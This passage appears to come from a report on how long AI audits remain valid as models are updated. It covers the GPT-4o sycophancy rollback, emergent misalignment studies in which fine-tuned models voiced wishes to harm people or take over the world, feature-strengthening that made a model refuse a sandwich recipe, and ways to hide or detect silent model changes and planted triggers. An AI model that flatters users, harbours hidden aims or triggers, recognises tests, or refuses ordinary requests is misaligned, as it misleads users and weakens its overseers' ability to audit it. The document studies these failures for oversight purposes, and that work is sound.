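The amount of training doesn't reliably predict how much a model's internals change. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had barely changed. The cosine between old and new activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was at least 0.9998. After distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, the cosine was between 0.79 and 0.96. Those were fairly small open models, though, so the results may be weak evidence about reinforcement learning in a model like Astra, whose control over its written reasoning rose sharply during that stage.

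### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

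OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several adjustments, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

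OpenAI had tested the update before release. The model generally did well on standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests focused mostly on misuse of the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own rules for the model discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were favourable.

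This case supports the premise in two ways. An audit of the previous version would have found less flattery, and that finding would have become out of date over two days in April. Testing each adjustment separately also failed to predict their combined effect. However, the flattery was obvious in ordinary conversation, and a test for it would probably have caught it. OpenAI later said it would add such tests and treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a release, but acknowledged that its tests could not catch everything. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) explains that fixed tests are poorly suited to finding side effects because they measure what their designers thought of beforehand, and a side effect is often something else.

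### Emergent misalignment

In another 2025 experiment, Betley and co-authors showed that training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a fairly small set of examples. These were about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The examples contained no violence or talk of power, yet when the researchers asked the model about other things, it sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

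Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini.

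The effect was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and using a similar amount of correct health advice instead cut it to 0.5%. A small update can therefore remove a fault as well as introduce one, so an auditor's report of such a fault may soon be out of date.

Later work found the effect less general than first reported. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed beforehand was 6%. Their own study compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both attempts. The fault usually appeared after the model had learned most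 of the task, so stopping the training early often avoided it. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models worse on the same test, and stopping early could prevent this only by giving up much of what the training was meant to teach.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data and found no clear relation between misalignment and model size, though this may reflect the choice of models. Its results also varied a good deal between models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is brittle. Misalignment and recovery both depended on seemingly minor properties of the training examples, and could partly be artefacts of the data or the testing method.

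These results make emergent misalignment less alarming as a forecast of what ordinary updates will do. But they also make an auditor's work harder, because she can't assume that an update's content shows which behaviours it will affect. Checking one extra behaviour may not be enough, since only five of the 15 affected cases in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. The old version might help her decide where to look. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict some of the variation in its answers afterwards.

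### Tools that still work after an update

Much of an auditor's work on a model's internals goes into building tools, and many of these still work after post-training. In one test, researchers use a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model to rebuild the activations of the chat model made from it. They then measure how well the chat model predicts text using the rebuilt activations. Tsatsos reports results from Kissane and co-authors showing that, for Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. However, the same approach worked poorly on Gemma v1 2B.

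A feature may also survive but change slightly in meaning. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study of three model families by Galichin and co-authors, in which the old features were still relevant to the chat models but became active in different patterns. An auditor who had labelled a feature "errors in code" on the old version would have to check the label on the new one.

Repeated training can make this worse. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models through five generations of retraining on model-generated text. The original autoencoder fitted the later generations badly. Training it further restored most of its reconstruction accuracy, but in the Pythia family, the few features that had best identified a concept still identified it less well. A low reconstruction error can therefore hide the loss of features an auditor relies on. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust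 and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found a deeper change in a model that matches images with text. Standard fine-tuning altered the directions themselves as well as how strongly they were active.

Tsatsos tested whether probes trained on one model still work on its successors. He trained a probe on each of four base models to separate dangerous requests from safe ones that used the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a distilled reasoning model from the same base. He measured how often the probe gave a random dangerous request a higher score than a random safe one, which would be 50% for guessing. The four probes did this 88% to 93% of the time on their own base models, and the rate changed by between −1.1 and +2.7 percentage points on the successors.

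The probes held up although the direction separating dangerous requests from safe ones had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe measures only the part of an activation that lies along its own direction. If only the rotation mattered, a probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups after a 30° rotation. On the distilled models the probes kept 88% to 98%, in each case more than this calculation predicts for the measured rotation. Some of the movement was probably in directions the probe does not measure. An auditor should therefore test directly whether a probe still works, as Tsatsos recommends, rather than infer it from how far the model has moved.

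But a probe that ranks requests correctly can still raise many false alarms. On a second set of requests, which sounded harmful but were judged safe, the probes at their default threshold wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. An auditor who reused both the probe and its threshold after the update could have blocked many more legitimate users.

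How well a probe transfers to a new version also depends on the position of the activations it uses. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a passage's authorship transferred well from base models to later versions when they used activations at the passage itself, but that post-training had reorganised the information at the position where the model forms its answer. A probe can therefore correctly detect that a model has represented something, even though the new version uses that information differently.

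Some internal directions have counterparts in unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a direction in Llama that made it flatter users and translated it into the activations of Qwen, another company's model. Strengthening the translated direction made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. This suggests that auditors can sometimes reuse earlier findings when they examine a new architecture, though a shared direction for flattery doesn't mean that both models flatter people equally often.

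### Finding what changed inside

If an update leaves most of a model intact, it may be more efficient to study only what changed. Researchers do this through *model diffing*, which compares the internals of two models to find differences. The name comes from the "diff" that programmers use to see which lines differ between two versions of a program. Researchers compare features rather than weights because an update can slightly alter billions of weights, which would make a list of the changes useless.

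Wang and colleagues used the method to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They started with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on the base model, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on the same 44 questions before and after the harmful training, and recorded the average activity of each feature.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
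3. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and suppressed the strongest candidates in the retrained models to see whether this reduced it.
4. They read the texts that most activated the ten features with the largest effects.

The most important feature was active on speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". They propose that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers. Because those characters also behave badly in other ways, the model's behavior would get worse overall. This plausibly explains how training on code could affect answers about money or power.

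The feature also gave an early warning, becoming substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers say their audit was easy because they already knew the fault and had questions that brought it out. The training was also brief, and they expected that longer post-training might require other tools.

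### Crosscoders

One such tool is the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for two models. The researcher runs the same text through model A and model B. The crosscoder combines both sets of activations into one list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds each model's activations with that model's own directions:

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + … + fₙdₙᴬ

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + … + fₙdₙᴮ

To see whether feature i belongs to one model or both, the researcher compares the lengths of its two directions:

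share of A = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature. A share near 1 suggests that only A has it, and a share near 0 suggests that only B does. If B is the updated model, an auditor would start with the features whose share is near 0.

Early crosscoders could make a concept look new when both versions of a model had it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traced this error to the sparsity penalty, which removes faint signals, as it does in a sparse autoencoder. The crosscoder may therefore miss a concept that was weak in the old version and detect it only in the new one, where it is strong. The auditor would then report a new concept when the update had only strengthened an old one. The remedy is a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and does not penalise activity.

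A crosscoder also tends to make the opposite error, missing features peculiar to one model, because it can reduce its total error most easily with features that serve both. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In tests on artificial data, they found more of the true differences this way, but also more false ones.

They then compared models with different architectures. In Qwen3-8B they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when they strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe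 for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Most features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend it only for initial screening. Some findings also varied with the random starting point of training. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in two of three runs. In preliminary experiments, the method had trouble comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which is closer to what an auditor faces after an ordinary update. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the approach to that case.

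The models in these comparisons had 8 to 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones. Companies can apply diffing to their own large models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used the method to track the rise of evaluation awareness while training Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that diffing might have flagged the flattering GPT-4o update before release, but nobody has shown this.

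### Traces of narrow training

An auditor may not need a crosscoder if the update was narrow enough. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the change in activations across the passages. They then translated this average into words, and also added it to the model's activations and had the model generate text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and a request for a joke produced something like a cake recipe when the average was added.

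They tested the method on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw the differences and could put five questions to both versions identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 questions and no access to the differences did so in 39%. In *AuditBench*, by contrast, access to a model's internals helped the auditing agent much less. One likely reason is that Minder and colleagues gave their agent the earlier version for comparison.

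*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions give to each possible next token, again on unrelated text, and looks for the tokens whose probabilities change most often. The paper reports better detection of hidden training objectives than an earlier method. Since the method uses only the models' outputs, a developer could allow it without giving the auditor the weights, though the auditor would need more detailed outputs than an ordinary customer sees.

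The traces fade when training is more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. In one model, Llama 3.2 1B, a tenth as much web text was enough to reduce the traces to the background level, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left few or no traces. The method therefore works better on the updates researchers make in experiments than on those companies usually release. A developer could also mix in other data to hide a narrow aim.

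### When it is enough to examine the difference

An auditor can reasonably examine only what changed if she has already audited the earlier version for the same claim, has both versions and the new training data, and knows that the update was brief and narrow. She should still rerun her behavioural tests, including some on subjects the update didn't cover, and recalibrate her probes. But she can skip relabelling every feature and repeating the long search for faults that the update had no apparent way to introduce.

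This shortcut is unsafe if the first audit missed a fault, because a fault present in both versions may not show up when they are compared. For example, if both versions behave well partly because they recognise tests, comparing them would not reveal this. The shortcut is also unsafe after broad post-training or a new first run, because there may be too many differences to examine or no reliable way to match the features. An auditor who examines the parts of an update separately could also repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o.

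Errors can also build up over a series of updates. If each comparison has a 5% chance of missing an important change, and the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one over 14 updates is just over 50%. The auditor could instead compare every new version with the last one she audited in full. She would then catch gradual changes that look harmless one at a time, but the two versions would differ more with each update, making her tools less reliable.

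## How long an audit of a served model stays true

An auditor can compare two versions of a model only if she has both and knows which is which. A company that buys access to a model over the internet usually knows it only by name. The company's software sends text to whatever model is served under that name and gets text back, and many outside auditors work the same way. An audit done in September may stop being accurate once the provider changes the model behind the name.

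### Version drift and product drift

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses the term *temporal validity* for the period during which an audit result remains true of whatever model is served under the audited name. Results about the same model can differ in temporal validity. For example, a finding that a model favours some people may stay true long after a finding about how much it favours them has become false.

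Two kinds of change can make an audit of a served model out of date. *Version drift* occurs when a provider changes how it serves a model but the name still refers to the same model. For example, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. *Product drift* occurs when a provider replaces or retires the model that the name refers to. On 8 October 2026, Google's changelog recorded that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still worked, and nothing in the responses showed the switch.

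Providers don't always know that a served model has drifted. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts how infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known early study of such changes. They queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the study compared explicitly different versions. It is therefore better evidence that successive versions differ than that a fixed version changes silently.

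Changed behaviour is also easy to mistake for lost ability. If a model starts putting a sentence of explanation before its code, it will fail a test that runs the whole answer as a program, even though the code is as good as before. An audit finding that the model's answers run would no longer be true, but a finding that the model can write the program would still hold.

### The same audit, a year later

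Facchini repeated one audit three times over 13 months. Each model had to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins. Of the six universities, Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented an elite education, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology an ordinary one. Each model judged each of the 216 resulting founders 25 times, for 5,400 calls in a run.

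The first wave, in September 2025, covered four models. The second, in September 2026, covered the only one of those still available, the successors of all four, and Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026 Facchini ran six models on the original pitch and five new pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls. The table shows what had happened to the first four models and how much notice their providers gave.

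| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice the provider's policy stated | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dated 14 April 2025 | Still served, with changed results; OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | None | About 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Together AI withdrew it in May 2026 from the service Facchini had used | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown |
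| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |

Only GPT-4.1 could be audited again under the same name. The name included a date, which customers take to mean a fixed version, and Facchini's prompts were exactly the same in both years. Yet the model offered founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026.

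Facchini reports such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By this measure, the elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. In 2025, founders with French names received more than those with White American names (0.30), but a year later this difference was gone. If a regulator had limited the gap for any origin group to 0.2, GPT-4.1 would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026, although nobody had announced a change.

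The evidence for this change is weaker than 5,400 calls a year might suggest. The calls reuse the same 36 names, so they aren't independent, just as thousands of rewordings of a few test scenarios wouldn't be. When Facchini allowed for this, none of the nine effects in the audit had changed significantly on its own after correction for multiple testing, but the nine taken together had. If the model had stayed the same, differences this large would turn up in about one in 200 audits. An auditor could therefore conclude that the old results no longer described the model, but couldn't say with confidence which of them were wrong.

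### What persisted in the successors

The elite premium appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers, but its size and form were much less consistent. The next table compares each of the first four models with its successor in September 2026. For GPT-4.1, it uses the repeat audit from the same day, so this is the only comparison without a year's delay between audits.

| Original and successor | Premium as Cohen's *d* | Average gap in euros |
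|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

Two auditors can reach opposite conclusions about whether a successor model is better if one measures the gap in euros and the other measures it as a share of the standard deviation (*d*). Mistral's premium shrank in euros but more than doubled as a share of the standard deviation, because the new model's offers varied much less, with a standard deviation of about €39,000 instead of €106,000. With OpenAI's models, the gap nearly doubled in euros while *d* hardly changed.

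DeepSeek's bias toward elite founders shifted mainly from how much money they received to whether they were funded at all. The old model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded €30,435 more. The new model funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. Under a rule based only on the amounts given to funded founders, this change would have counted as an improvement.

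When Facchini varied the pitch in October, the premium held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed no premium at all for a climate technology company.

### How much this one study can support

This is a single preprint about one task, and it can't identify what changed in GPT-4.1. OpenAI might have changed how it served the model (version drift) or put another model behind the dated name (product drift), and the outputs look the same in either case. The first wave also didn't record which model the service reported using, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from then, so Facchini relies on the original program to show which model it called.

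It is also unclear how much a model's results vary when nothing has changed. Five weeks after the second audit, GPT-4.1's premium was almost unchanged at 0.38, which suggests that the fall over the year was real. But Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, more than GPT-4.1's had moved in a year. Facchini ran each repeat only once and can't say whether Claude really changed. An audit can go out of date within weeks if it did, but if the rise was only variation between runs, a drop like GPT-4.1's is weaker evidence of a real change.

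Facchini also framed the theory and most of the hypotheses after collecting the first two waves of data, and says that these results are consistent with the theory but do not confirm it. Only the prediction about the new pitches preceded the data used to test it. A 2025 study by Yang Chen and co-authors, which Facchini cites, suggests more stability, since an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers on 18 biases in managers' decisions.

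The retirements are better documented than the drift. Facchini read the public documents of the five providers and Together AI and found that stated notice periods for generally available models ranged from none to six months. Anthropic promises 60 days. In the two cases where the actual notice could be compared with the stated period, the provider gave half the stated time, though OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable. So a company that relies on an audit for a year, as New York City's hiring law permits, has no assurance that the audited model will last that long.

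### Detecting a silent change

Customers and auditors don't have to wait for an announcement, because they can compare a model's answers over time. Suppose an auditor asks a model four times to name a fruit and gets apple, apple, apple and pear. A month later the same name returns apple, pear, pear and pear. She scores every pair of answers 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and calculates:

distance = average score among old answers + average score among new answers − 2 × average score between old and new

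Three of the six pairs of old answers match, which gives 0.5, and the new answers also give 0.5. Of the 16 pairs of one old and one new answer, six match, which gives 0.375. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

To judge whether 0.25 is large, she pools the eight answers and divides them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. If the model hasn't changed, each division was equally likely. Of the 70 divisions, 34 (49%) give a distance of 0.25 or more, so she has no evidence of a change. If she had asked 40 times on each date and got the same proportions, only about one division in 67,000 would give a distance that large.

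Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this kind of two-sample test into a practical audit. They had models continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. Because long answers rarely match exactly, the test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. In simulations, it typically detected an altered model 77% of the time, with false alarms limited to 5%. The alterations included storing the weights with fewer digits and adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that marks text as machine-written. The test also often detected further training on computer code, even though the passages had nothing to do with code.

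They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test.

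When a model's weights are published, an auditor can compare the served model with a fixed copy. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires an authentic copy for this comparison, so it works only for open models. With a closed model, the auditor has to save a set of answers on the day of the audit, because otherwise nobody can reconstruct how the model served under that name answered that day.

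### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Gao and colleagues' test costs little to run once, but running it every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $146 a year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced this to 14 cents a year with a test that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compare averages over many requests. In experiments on small open models, the test could detect a single step of further training.

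The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, 42% of services would go a year without one. But the rate varied greatly between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per service per year, while OpenAI's 19 services had none. That is some reason for caution about Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, although the monitoring covered only part of the same year. The researchers also asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it regularly makes changes.

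Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities, so they developed a test that needs only the model's answers. They turn off random sampling, so that the model should always pick its most likely token, and look for short prompts where the top two tokens are almost exactly tied. The answers to these prompts still vary, because tiny differences in the calculation decide which token is picked. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the model always gives the same answer.

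Suppose a prompt returns "yes" and "no" equally often, and an auditor collects ten answers at the audit and ten later. She reports a change if one set contains a word that the other lacks. An unchanged model can trigger a false alarm only if all ten answers in at least one set are the same, which has a chance of at most 0.4%. If the model has changed and now always answers "yes", she misses the change only if the ten old answers were also all "yes", which has a chance of 1 in 1,024.

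The researchers monitored 53 inexpensive services this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for one Mistral model now went to an entirely different one. The other seven had no such confirmation.

### What a detected change means

None of these tests shows why the answers changed or whether the change affects the audited claim. A new graphics chip, a rewritten instruction and a replacement model can all trigger the same alarm. Gao and colleagues found that the distance they measured accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy changes on programming problems. A test sensitive enough to detect one step of training will also raise alarms over changes that leave every audited finding intact, so an alarm justifies rerunning the audit but not withdrawing it.

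An auditor can conclude even less from a test that finds no change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examines unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, warns that passing Gao and colleagues' test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts used. Someone could add a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain phrase and leave the answers about fruit unchanged. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and send them to the old model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues think this would risk inconsistencies that others could discover, which would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

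### Certifying updates in advance

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study mathematically whether an auditor could certify some updates in advance if the provider said beforehand what kinds it might make. Their main example is statistical parity, the difference between two groups in how often they receive a favourable decision. If a lender approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the difference is 0.08.

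Yan and Zhang's earlier approach required the updated model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of audit questions. Ajarra and Basu object that a set large enough to guarantee fairness also fixes nearly everything else about the model, so the owner can hardly update it. Their own method lets individual decisions change as long as the difference between the groups stays the same.

The auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of every model the owner might switch to. *Weak* auditing requires her to find one of these models whose difference between the groups matches the current model's within a chosen margin, and *strong* auditing requires her to find all of them. The applicant population and the property she is checking stay fixed. The theory therefore shows how many decisions she needs to see to pick out the updates that preserve fairness,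 but it doesn't show that updates preserve fairness in general.

For weak auditing of a finite list of N possible models, with margin ε and a probability of error of at most δ, the number of decisions is at most on the order of:

(18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ)

With 1,000 possible models, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 86,000 decisions. Allowing a million possible models raises the number only to about 136,000, but narrowing the margin to 0.01 multiplies it by 25. An auditor who already has the new model needs only about 1,540 decisions to estimate its difference between two groups to within 0.05, at 95% confidence. The 86,000 figure is a worst-case bound, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, waiting for an update and testing it will often take fewer decisions, provided that somebody tells the auditor the update has arrived.

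When the list of possible models is infinite, the number of decisions an audit needs depends on how many distinct patterns of treatment the models can produce across the two groups. Ajarra and Basu measure this with what they call the SP dimension, and the number of decisions needed grows at least in proportion to it. If this dimension is infinite, no number of decisions is enough. It is finite for a real model, but a network with hundreds of billions of weights can produce so many patterns that the guarantee might require more decisions than anyone could collect.

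The researchers tested the method on much smaller models, replacing a simple statistical classifier with a small neural network or a set of decision trees. With 1,000 decisions from a dataset on criminal reoffending, their estimate of the difference between groups was off by about 0.02. They consider the framework promising for language models but leave applying it to them for future work. A provider would first have to tell auditors which updates it might make, and the documents that Facchini read contain no commitment to do so.

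### Biases shared by a class and faults peculiar to one model

Some findings can outlast the model they came from because other models share the same property. Facchini suggests that the elite premium is one of these. Language models learn from similar texts, which reflect investors' long-standing preference for graduates of famous universities, so a newly trained model is likely to learn it too. An auditor who found the premium in four models in 2025 could have correctly predicted it in their successors.

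Such a prediction is uncertain because it rests on 16 runs involving ten different models. Even if these were independent draws from all comparable models, up to 26% of the others could lack the premium under the rule for clean tests. Several come from the same company, so they aren't independent, and the real uncertainty is larger. Gao and colleagues also found that models from one family usually write more alike than models of similar size from different families, but that some generations of GPT differed considerably. Two models from the same company may therefore not share a bias.

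A prediction about the class also gives only the direction of the bias. A fund that wants to correct for the premium needs to know how large it is in its current model, and whether it affects who gets money or how much they get. Facchini's successors differed in both the size of the premium and which of these decisions it affected.

An auditor cannot find a fault peculiar to one model by testing other models. The flattery that OpenAI introduced into GPT-4o in April 2025 came from a particular combination of training adjustments, and tests of other companies' models could not have revealed it. The same is true of a hidden aim or a planted trigger phrase. To show that a model is free of such a fault, the auditor has to examine that model, and repeat the examination when the provider serves a different model under the same name.

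## How fast versions arrive and how long an audit takes

To examine every new version in time, auditors must finish one audit before the next version arrives. The argument's fourth premise is that they can't.

Suppose a developer releases a new version every T weeks, and an auditor who starts on release day needs a weeks to finish. The current version has no finished audit for its first a weeks and has one for the remaining T − a. The share of its life that a finished audit covers is:

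coverage = 1 − a/T if a is less than T, otherwise 0

| Length of audit | New version every 5 weeks | Every 7 weeks | Every 11 weeks | Every 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 80% | 86% | 91% | 96% |
| 3 weeks | 40% | 57% | 73% | 88% |
| 5 weeks | 0% | 29% | 55% | 81% |
| 11 weeks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 58% |

Hiring more teams raises the number of audits but doesn't shorten any of them. If versions arrive every five weeks and an audit takes 11 weeks, one team that always starts on a release day can audit every third version. Three teams can audit them all, but each audit still ends 11 weeks after its version came out, by which time the developer has released two more.

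Extra people can shorten an audit if they work on independent parts, such as tests of biology and tests of hacking. They can't speed up steps that have to happen in order, like finding a fault and then looking for its cause. Suitable people are also scarce. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

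Auditors could instead start before the release. If the developer hands over the version p weeks early, coverage rises to 1 − (a − p)/T, and it is complete when p equals a. But the public must then wait a weeks for a version that is already finished. If the developer keeps training that version in the meantime, the auditor will have tested a different version from the one released. If the developer's own staff use the version during the wait, they do so before the audit is finished.

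### Release dates

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. These releases were 45, 39 and 21 days apart, an average of 35. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces another release on 9 November, which raises the average to 38 days. Releases were further apart at the start of the year. According to dates from the research organisation Epoch AI, Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 came 70 days after that.

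These are only Anthropic's two most capable tiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) announced a cheaper model on 30 June, and its *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) announced the smallest on 7 October. Sonnet 5.5 appeared shortly before Haiku 5.5. In all, Anthropic released eight models from 9 June to 9 November, an average of 22 days apart.

However, Opus 5.5 did not replace Fable 5.1. Anthropic sells four tiers side by side, and Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5* compares them as products for different uses. The averages above therefore show how often auditors got a new model to examine, which matters for their workload. For coverage, T should be the time until a successor arrives in the same tier. Fable 5 was the current model in its tier for 84 days, Fable 5.1 for 69 and Opus 5 for 60. At these values, a five-week audit would cover 42% to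 58% of a version's life, compared with none of it if T were 35 days.

An older version may also stay available after its successor arrives. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2. A business that used it for that whole year could rely on an 11-week audit for 79% of the time, if the served model did not change in the way Facchini suspects GPT-4.1 did. People who use whatever model a chat product gives them don't benefit. For example, Sonnet 5 became the default for Anthropic's free users on the day it came out.

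The workload is much heavier for an auditor who follows the whole industry. TecAdmin counts eight releases by four companies between 9 and 18 November 2026. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, use the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an auditor could apply some findings to both but would have to test the safeguards separately.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many test scores into one, has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. The index is a commonly quoted source for the pace of AI, but these figures measure competition between companies, not how often they replace versions. A company can update a model that never leads the index, or keep a model in use for a year after a rival overtakes it.

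### How long outside reviews have taken

Access terms are rarely public, so the best available evidence for *a* is the dates on auditors' reports. The table lists METR's work on Anthropic in 2026. The last column includes only the two most capable tiers.

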